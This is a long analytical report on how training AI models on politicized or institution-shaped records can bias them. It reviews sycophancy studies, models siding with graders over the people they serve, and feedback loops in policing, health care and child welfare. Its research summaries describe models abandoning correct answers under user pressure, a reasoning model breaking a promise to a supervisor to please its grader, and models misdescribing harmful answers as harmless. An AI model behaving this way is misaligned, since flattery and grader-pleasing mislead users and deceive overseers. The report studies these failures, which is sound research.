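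*Don't Blame The Preferences* checked this by testing published versions of three open models from each stage, and trained no new ones. The factual test challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the opinion test, a user described their background and views, then asked which of two positions the model supported. A score of 50% on this test would mean the model agreed and disagreed equally often. The social test used requests for advice and measured habits such as validating the user's feelings and accepting a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

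| Test | Model | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
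| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

On average, the models were as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. The fine-tuned models scored higher for sycophancy than the pretrained ones by 8 to 20 points on opinions and 27 to 35 points on the social test, but 8 to 18 points lower on factual questions. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points.

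Some results differ from the averages. SmolLM3 went through an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, after which it abandoned only 24.5% of its correct factual answers. Fine-tuning then more than doubled that figure. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which came after preference training.

The study also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a direction associated with sycophancy. Examples from fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy, because many of the fine-tuning examples came from other AI models that had been through preference training.

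The highest-scoring datasets had many named people and cheerful words such as "glad", while the lowest-scoring were dry and factual. Fine-tuning on intelligence assessments, which are usually dry, might therefore add little flattery. But the direction might not detect a slanted assessment, because an assessment can agree with a president without flattering anyone, and the direction came from examples of agreement with users who stated their views openly.

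### Deference from pretraining, caving from later training

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 published versions of models from five families, again without training any. They separated how firmly a model held an answer from how far a suggestion moved it. The lead is the log of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one:

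lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and 10% to the suggested one, a lead of about 2.1. A push of 1.5 would leave its answer unchanged. The same push would switch the model to the suggested answer if the probabilities started at 50% and 25%, a lead of about 0.7.

Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger but changed accuracy far less. A fine-tuned model may therefore change fewer answers because it is more certain, even if it gives the user's opinion as much weight as before. This certainty also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

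Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. A professor's statement influenced the models more than the same statement from a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each model family and dataset, and the direction of the difference was the same before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases. So an agency's model would probably rank sources by credibility before the agency trained it on any assessments.

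Much of the shift in the models' answers did not depend on credibility, since naming an answer without endorsing it moved them at least half as far as the professor's statement did. If the same holds for retrieved documents, a model could give a claim more weight because it appears in a search result, even if the document rejects it. A user who insisted on an answer also influenced the models more than the professor did, whereas Kumar and Chopra usually found that sources had more influence than users. Whether users or sources have more influence evidently depends on the wording.

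The tendency to give way to users came instead from training after pretraining. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, pretrained models mostly kept it, while the final versions abandoned more than half of their weakly held answers. If the user named an alternative, the models with later training switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. In most of these models, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent the switch, but Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters of its firmest answers.

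These results seem to contradict *Don't Blame The Preferences*, in which pretrained models yielded to rebuttals on factual questions more than their fine-tuned successors did. A difference between the tests may explain this. The rebuttals in that study escalated to arguments and citations, so the pretrained models may have been deferring to a claim in the text. Yao and colleagues used an objection with no evidence. Both studies found that conversational models already yielded to rebuttals after supervised fine-tuning.

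### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more agreeable. Such training typically fits a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then pushes the language model toward answers with high rewards. If π₀(y|x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the strength of the push, the ideal result is

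π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y))

Suppose β is 1 and every answer that agrees with the user's false belief earns a reward one point higher than every answer that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 30% of the time would agree 54% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time. If corrections earned the higher reward, the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

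Preference training therefore amplifies a tendency the model already has, and its effect is largest when the model is unsure. Intelligence questions are often uncertain, so they are more exposed to this effect than trivia questions.

To check the theory on existing models, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring answer from larger batches increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

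Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. They did not test this. If they are right, an agency should be wary of letting the official who requested an assessment decide whether the draft becomes a training example.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models to find out where the tendency to agree with users comes from. They studied contrastive preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. During this stage of OLMo 3's training, the share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. Yet the training data contained no clear example of a model giving way. Of about 260,000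 pairs of answers, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for an update.

The increase in sycophancy came from a difference between the two models that had written much of the training data. The model that wrote the preferred answers gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the one that wrote the rejected answers. When the researchers swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Across 15 newly trained models, the log of the ratio between the two writing models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase.

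The stage-by-stage studies are consistent with the theory's mechanism, which allows preference training to move sycophancy in either direction. All three studies that tested Tülu 3 found that its official preference training slightly reduced the tendency to abandon correct answers. When Blank and colleagues retrained it with answers from the mismatched pair of authors, the rate more than doubled. The studies disagree about the size of the effect in OLMo 3, which was 20 points in Blank and colleagues' test and 3.3 points on the factual test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The harsher rebuttals in the second test may have left less room for an increase, since the model was already abandoning 60.5% of its correct answers.

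An agency's approved and returned drafts form similar pairs. If deferential analysts wrote most of the approved drafts and independent ones wrote most of the returned drafts, a model trained on the comparison might become deferential even if every draft was about routine subjects. Deleting politicized documents might not help. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible, with little effect. However, models wrote the text in their experiment, and human analysts may not leave as consistent a trace in neutral text.

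### Siding with the grader

An analyst writes for both the policymaker who will use a draft and the reviewer who must approve it first. In the closest experimental parallel, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether a model does what the process scoring its work favors or what the people it is supposed to serve want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) began with versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run and had received no safety training. OpenAI's own account is titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

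The researchers gave the models new beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy of each model, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. In a second copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders wanted, never how an AI should behave. The measure is

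gap = (rate of a behavior when the grader wants it) − (rate when the other party wants it)

so a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

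The researchers also measured harmless choices of coding style that set the grader against users, company leaders or European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during training in all three pairings. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little, so the late version had not simply become more obedient to authority.

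Training on approved drafts could have a similar effect, because a model can earn approval by predicting what managers will accept. The model might then write a candid assessment when the context suggests that the reader is a strict tradecraft reviewer, and a slanted one when the reader seems to be a political appointee. Tests with only strict reviewers would miss the slant.

An archive could also give a model the beliefs, since training on emails and guidance about what senior officials like resembles training on the invented memos. Adding such documents to finished intelligence would help investigators find politicization but could also teach a model whom to please.

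The parallel has limits. An agency's few thousand approvals would not match the extensive reinforcement learning with automated graders that o3 went through. The evidence of growth over time comes from one training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. In an online discussion of the paper, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a member of the team suggested using the method to study sycophancy but said they had not explored its wider uses much.

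An early version of the experiment also shows why a test needs parties who disagree. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leaders and then told it only that European law favored a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, if a reviewer, a policymaker and the evidence all favor the same conclusion, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model is following.

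### Whether justifications carry a belief with them

A model that learns to reproduce a politicized assessment's arguments, as well as its conclusion, might also absorb the outlook behind them and apply it to questions the assessment never addressed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested something similar with beliefs about the self.

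Researchers trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs, for example that the speaker was incapable or unlovable, but the reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions about other matters, including how they would cope with a problem and why an event had happened. The share of answers that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from an average of 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this effect.

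The belief also changed behavior on unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from an "incapable" speaker answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on reactions from a "capable" one, even on factual questions that both could answer. If intelligence records have a similar effect, a model trained on the work of analysts who had learned to avoid trouble might withhold judgments it could make correctly.

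Presenting the same sentences at a distance reduced the spread but did not stop it. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| How the training text presented the reactions | Rise in the trained belief on other questions |
|---|---|
| As the model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| As another person's thoughts | 16.5 points |
| As entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| As examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

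Training a model to write "we assess" in an agency's voice is most like the first row. Labeling each text as something analysts wrote in 2002 is closer to the second row, so the label would probably reduce the transfer but not prevent it.

The effect weakened when Wu and colleagues replaced some of the training replies with replies based on a different belief. A few politicized reports in a varied archive might therefore have little influence beyond their own subject. An assumption that runs through every assessment of a country, as with Iraq's weapons, is more like the experiment's consistent training sets. But beliefs about the self may spread more easily than beliefs about a foreign government, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with political arguments.

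### Motivated reasoning

People who want to reach a conclusion often judge the evidence in its favor too generously, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) prompted ten finished models with the materials from four studies of political opinion, but did not train them. In one of the original studies, telling some participants that they would have to justify their party preference made them more likely to agree with their party.

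No model closely followed the human pattern. The highest rank correlation between a model and people was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the experimental conditions ranked in the same order for both, and most correlations were far lower. The models also rated the strength of arguments differently than people did. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to exclude them from some of the four comparisons, and Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four.

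Models may still be susceptible to motivated reasoning. A model could respond strongly to a hint about which answer is wanted without resembling the participants in these studies. The experiment also cannot show what a model would learn from thousands of arguments that people wrote to support a conclusion they already favored.

Training can change a model's reasoning as well as its answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models to earn approval from users, some of whom rewarded harmful behavior. The models' written reasoning began to justify that behavior, and the models described their harmful answers as harmless when asked afterwards. The paper calls this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but cautions that written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer.

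Joswin and colleagues saw a related problem without training the model. In one medical question, the model correctly reasoned that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate. Given a physician's wrong hint, it repeated that reasoning but chose an option that listed bicarbonate as high. A careful reviewer could catch that contradiction. In other cases, the model argued for the hinted answer, and a reviewer would have to check the argument against the evidence to find the error.

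## Deployed systems trained on institutional decisions

In laboratory studies, researchers know which labels are wrong because they introduced the errors. Police departments, hospitals and child-welfare agencies have trained models on whatever records they had, and outsiders have since checked some of those models against other evidence. In each of these cases, the label recorded something the institution did, which was not what the model's users wanted to know.

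| Field | Label in the training data | What users wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Drug crimes in police records | Where people commit drug crimes |
| Health care | The cost of a patient's care | How sick the patient is |
| Child welfare | Removal of a child from home | Whether the child is in danger |
| Emergency medicine | A procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, among patients doctors tested | Whether a patient has a dangerous heart condition |

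### Drug arrests in Oakland

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where crime would happen. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* traces the algorithm to a method for predicting aftershocks. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's 2010 records of drug crimes and had it choose places to patrol in 2011.

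Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Estimates from a national survey showed drug use spread much more evenly across the city. The predictive policing algorithm mostly chose areas that police already focused on. It would have directed patrols at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Isaac argued in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that departments used such software "to validate police decisions".

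PredPol's maker replied that the software used no data on race, but a neighborhood's location can reveal much the same information. Lum and Isaac did not retrain the algorithm on the survey estimates, so their study does not show how much a better label would have helped.

The study was also a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) pointed out, used no actual PredPol predictions. Independent reviews were rare because companies did not release their raw data. Researchers including PredPol's founders ran a randomized trial in Los Angeles and found that the software did not significantly change the racial makeup of arrests. But they compared it with maps drawn by police analysts, so the trial shows only that the software was no more biased than existing practice.

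Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. That year, reporters at The Markup compared 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with police reports and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime.

### Police departments under investigation

The Oakland records reflected where officers patrolled. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) were concerned about a more serious problem, that false arrests and illegal stops would become training data. They identified 13 jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful or biased practices.

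They also discuss "juked stats", a phrase from the television series The Wire for figures that police manipulate to make crime appear to fall. This is the closest match in policing to a politicized intelligence record, because subordinates change the record to suit their superiors. A model trained on such figures would learn that crime had fallen in the districts whose commanders were under the most pressure.

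Chicago's predictive system flagged essentially the same groups that the Justice Department identified as targets of biased policing, according to GlobalSpec's *Study*. The overlap is consistent with the model learning the bias but doesn't prove that it did, since those groups might also have faced more violence. Richardson and colleagues audited legal findings and public documents, not the models. They did not measure how many bad records entered a training set or retrain a system without those records.

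In 2019, Chicago abandoned its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings. A RAND evaluation had found that people on an early version of the list were no more likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one.

### Health-care cost as a stand-in for need

The best evidence on replacing a label comes from a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In a 2019 article in Science, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues compared the program's risk scores with patients' medical records. The program based each score on the predicted cost of the patient's care. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients received lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

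The program predicted cost accurately for both groups, so a developer who checked only whether it was calibrated to its label would have found almost nothing wrong. Obermeyer's team could find the error because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses and test results.

The team then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The team also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York regulators asked the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to investigate.

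This is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the bias, because the patients and their data stayed the same. An intelligence agency could make the same comparison on subjects where it has both its original assessments and later findings from inspectors.

### Child-welfare screening

Since 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years. Removal depends partly on the danger to the child, but also on caseworkers, judges and which families come to the county's attention.

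Researchers reported in 2022 that following the model alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. Workers reduced the gap to 9 points by overriding some of its recommendations. The gap doesn't directly measure error, because nobody had an independent record of which children were in danger.

An early version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, which depends on neighbors and teachers as well as on the family. The county later dropped that label and kept removal, which is itself an institutional decision. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the change. Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022, while Allegheny kept its model after the criticism.

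### Heart conditions that doctors did not test for

In the other cases, the institution had a label for everyone in its records. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied a case in which doctors' decisions determined who had a label at all. The study's models read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the syndrome only with an invasive test, so most emergency patients never get a definite answer.

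The researchers used data from patients who had the test to train three models to predict whether doctors then inserted a stent or performed bypass surgery. Each model's score measures how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't, and guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. The researchers then applied them to 65,854 emergency visits without testing and checked for serious heart problems over the next 30 days. The scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so the models tended to rank patients who didn't have these problems above those who did.

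The reversal occurs because some forms of the disease don't show on an ECG. Doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat normal readings as a sign of higher risk.

Satellite images could mislead a model in the same way. Suppose 40% of busy-looking sites and 10% of quiet-looking ones hold a weapons program. Leaders inspect every busy site, but they inspect a quiet site only after a tip. They receive tips for 80% of the quiet sites with a program and 5% of those without. Inspectors then find programs at 64% of the quiet sites they visit and 40% of the busy ones. A model trained on images of inspected sites would rate quiet sites as more likely than busy ones to hold a program, when they are actually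 less likely to.

Schubert and colleagues also trained models at a second hospital, in Chongqing, each with a different label, and evaluated them on the same untested emergency patients.

| Label | Accuracy among untested patients |
|---|---|
| Blocked artery, often visible on an ECG | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
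| Unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG | 0.310 |

A valid diagnosis can thus be a bad label if the model's input contains no sign of it. An agency could have this problem if it trained a model to predict foreign leaders' intentions from satellite images, even if it later learned the truth about every case it investigated. The study's outcomes are imperfect, though, since some missed cases cause no serious problem within 30 days and some serious problems have other causes.

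### How a record trains the next model

All of these models learned from decisions people had already made. Once an institution acts on a model's output, the model also influences the decisions that will train its successor. In policing, for example, suppose people commit equal numbers of drug offenses in neighborhoods A and B.

1. The department trains a model on records that happen to show 12 offenses in A and 10 in B.
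2. The model ranks A higher, so the department sends an extra patrol there.
3. The extra officers record offenses that police would otherwise have missed. A now produces 20 records a month, while B still produces 10.
4. The department retrains the model on all its records, and the model ranks A higher again.

After a year, the records show 252 offenses in A and 130 in B. An initial difference of two, which could have been chance, now looks like proof that A has nearly twice as much drug crime. Lum and Isaac make the same point in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, arguing that even if a department started with representative data, acting on the algorithm would make the data unrepresentative.

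The department can avoid the loop if it keeps a record of its own actions. If neighborhood A had twice as many patrols as neighborhood B, dividing offenses by patrols would show that the two were alike. Intelligence agencies would need a similar record of how much a model contributed to each assessment.

Police departments now face this problem with written records too. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, warns that officers may favor software that describes their conduct flatteringly. Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera footage, does not track which parts officers edited. Laperruque does not measure sycophancy in these reports, and an auditor could not easily do so without edit records.

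### When an AI draft becomes finished intelligence

If an analyst approves a slanted draft from one of the CIA's planned AI coworkers, the draft becomes a finished assessment. A later system might retrieve that assessment as evidence or be trained on it. The next draft could then repeat the slanted judgment with an official source to support it.

How far the slant grows depends on how much analysts rely on the drafts. Let rₜ be the probability in the latest finished assessment, which the model repeats in its next draft. The analyst gives the draft a weight of w and the evidence, which supports a probability of q, a weight of 1 − w. Leaders' preferences add d each time:

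rₜ₊₁ = w·rₜ + (1 − w)·q + d

If nothing else changes, the estimate settles at q + d/(1 − w). With evidence that supports 30% and pressure that adds only 5 points per round, the results are:

| Weight on the AI draft | Eventual estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 80% |

If each new assessment gives 80% weight to the previous one, a slant too small for most reviewers to notice in a single round eventually adds 25 points. If the pressure stopped, half of the accumulated slant would still remain after three more rounds, whereas analysts who weighed the evidence from scratch would remove it in one round. People can create this loop without AI. Much of the 2002 estimate on Iraq, for example, came from earlier papers. A model would make the copying faster and could spread one judgment across many subjects.

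No published study has measured this loop in an intelligence agency. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by CETaS, a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warns that a system trained on past military intelligence might repeat old assessments instead of analyzing present circumstances. It adds that a biased model could influence what an agency collects, and then become more confident because the new data share its bias.

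The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished assessments also usually leave out the rival explanations analysts considered and their doubts about sources. A model trained only on these assessments would therefore miss some of the best reasons to question them. The article suggests that AI could record each step of the analysis, which would let later systems learn from those steps as well as the conclusion.

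### How often people catch a model's mistakes

The weight w in the formula depends partly on psychology. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is their tendency to reject its advice even when they should trust it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how advice from AI and from humans affected the decisions of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with some background and 16% among those with the most. People also switched more often on harder tasks, which is a concern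 because many intelligence questions are hard. But these rates combine good and bad advice, so they don't show how often AI advice led people to the wrong answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who did the same task, were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

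Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested. This is sensible if the testing was good, but an agency that tested a decision aid only against its own archive could give analysts the same reassurance without good reason.

Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion but acknowledge that some participants may have trusted their first answer. They suspect that military training explains the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but the study can't establish that because the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds and took the survey three years after the public did. They could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, whereas an analyst has no such guide to a foreign leader's intentions.

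The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to fix its mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favorably. In an agency, approving a draft takes one click, but correcting it may require rereading dozens of reports and arguing with a manager.

A technical fault once caused Allegheny County's child-welfare tool to display wrong scores. Researchers found that workers were less likely to follow its recommendations when the scores were wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The workers had other information about each family. Intelligence analysts could similarly resist a faulty AI draft if they read the raw reporting first, but not if they read the draft instead.

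CETaS interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people from British intelligence and assessment bodies and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain them. They scrutinized fictional AI findings about election security much more than they would other intelligence, but they knew that the findings came from AI and that researchers were watching. The exercise took place in January 2024, and CETaS expected officials to demand less reassurance as AI became familiar. An AI-written judgment inside an ordinary assessment might receive no special scrutiny, because officials generally take an assessment's confidence ratings at face value.

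Practitioners also worry, based on professional experience, that AI drafts sound authoritative, that busy analysts will accept them uncritically, and that junior staff will lose practice in forming judgments. If intelligence is delegated work, as Martin argues, an analyst who accepts an AI draft has delegated it again. These concerns are plausible, but nobody has published measurements of how often such problems occur. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory notes that it remains unclear how analysts use a model's statements of uncertainty, or how those statements affect their reliance on the model.

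### Why intelligence is harder to audit

Hospitals have thousands of similar patients, while an agency may have only a few assessments of a particular weapons program. If 10 of 20 events forecast at 70% happened, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way, so an auditor could not rule out that the forecasts were well calibrated. With 2,000 forecasts and the same 50% success rate, the margin would be about 2 points and the miscalibration would be obvious.

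Outcomes are also easier to observe in medicine than in intelligence. Schubert and colleagues could look up what happened to patients within 30 days, whereas officials still disagree about whether Venezuela's government directed a gang. Outcomes in policing are less certain than in medicine because nobody has a complete record of drug crime, but Lum and Isaac had a survey that did not depend on arrests. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to audit an intelligence archive in a similar way.

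The bias in politicized intelligence may also be less stable than the bias in hospital spending. Hospitals spent less on Black patients year after year, so Obermeyer's team could measure the pattern and correct for it. Leaders' preferences can reverse after an election, so a correction based on one administration's assessments could make a model's errors worse under the next.

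## Remedies and a direct test using declassified records

Developers have several ways to correct, reweight or attach warnings to flawed labels. Nearly all come from other fields, and each depends on an assumption that intelligence records may violate.

### Rewarding forecasts for what happened

An agency could reward a model for predicting events instead of reproducing what analysts wrote. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,120 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw only articles published before a cutoff date. It made four forecasts per question, each with written reasoning, and training made the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely.

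They scored forecasts with a logarithmic rule, but the Brier score works similarly. Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event does not happen. The Brier scores are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.30, so training reinforces the first two forecasts and discourages the others.

This training removes the institution's judgment from the target. In the earlier example, where leaders' commitment raised the reported probability from 30% to 70%, the model would earn the best average score by answering 30%. Recalibration has to adjust all 70% forecasts in the same way, but this training lets the model respond to anything in the prompt. The model could therefore correct the politicized cases and leave the others unchanged, provided the training questions included enough politicized cases.

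In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and compared five scoring rules.

| Model and test | Brier score before → after | Calibration error before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 news questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
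| GPT-OSS-120B with a Brier reward, 965 news questions | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with a logarithmic reward, same questions | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

On the 965 questions, a forecaster who always answered 28.5%, the overall rate, would score 0.204. The choice of rule also matters. A rule that mostly penalized errors near 50% reduced GPT-OSS's calibration error only to 0.095. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), rewarding a model only for being right can worsen calibration, because such a reward penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one.

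The assumption most likely to fail is that someone can establish the outcome. Both experiments discarded questions without a clear answer, and the GPT-OSS questions resolved within 7 to 90 days, so a question about the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes would not have qualified. A model could therefore learn to forecast elections and tariffs well while keeping a slant about secret weapons programs. Neither experiment began with a model that had learned a slant, so neither tested whether the training would remove one. In the Qwen experiment, another language model determined the outcomes from later news. If a government is the only source on what a missile strike hit, that method would record the government's claim as the outcome.

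### Weighting analysts by reliability

When outcomes are missing, an agency could try to learn which analysts to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a model and estimate each annotator's reliability at the same time, using only the labels and the annotators' identities. For a question with K possible answers, they assume that annotator i gives label y with probability

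P(y | question, i) = βᵢ · p(y | question) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

where p is the model's own probability and βᵢ is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for a perfect expert. Training adjusts the model and every β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose the model gives one of three answers a 10% probability, and an annotator chooses it. If β is 0.9, the label pulls the model toward that answer 73% as strongly as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. If β is 0.1, the pull is only 3% as strong, because the method attributes the label to guessing.

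In one test, crowd workers had labeled Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, and half of the workers in the pool were unreliable. With one label per comment, REALM raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for training on correct labels. On other questions with simulated errors, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by an average of 5 points. It made almost no difference when the labels came from trained raters of similar quality, and analysts trained by the same agency may resemble those raters.

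REALM gives each annotator one reliability value for all questions of the same kind. But an office could be excellent on trade and unreliable on any subject on which the president has committed to a position. A version with separate values for each task would help only if the agency already knew how to divide the subjects. Reliability is also hard to estimate on yes-or-no questions. On one such set, REALM gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a value of only 0.28. The method also does not apply to free text, so a developer would first have to reduce each assessment to a choice from a fixed list.

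### Agencies that err together

REALM's formula assumes that annotators make errors independently. Suppose three agencies are each right 70% of the time on questions where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If all three independently answer "yes", the probability that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 70%.

Shared errors can also lead a method to rate the only correct agency as the least reliable. Suppose four agencies answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is always "no". Three agencies share a false assumption and always answer "yes", while the fourth always answers "no". If the model learns "yes" and treats the fourth agency as guessing, REALM's loss is 100 × log 2, or about 69. If the model learns "no" and treats the other three as guessing, the loss is about 208. Training therefore favors the false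 answer. Before the Iraq war, REALM could have given the lowest reliability to the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to reject the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

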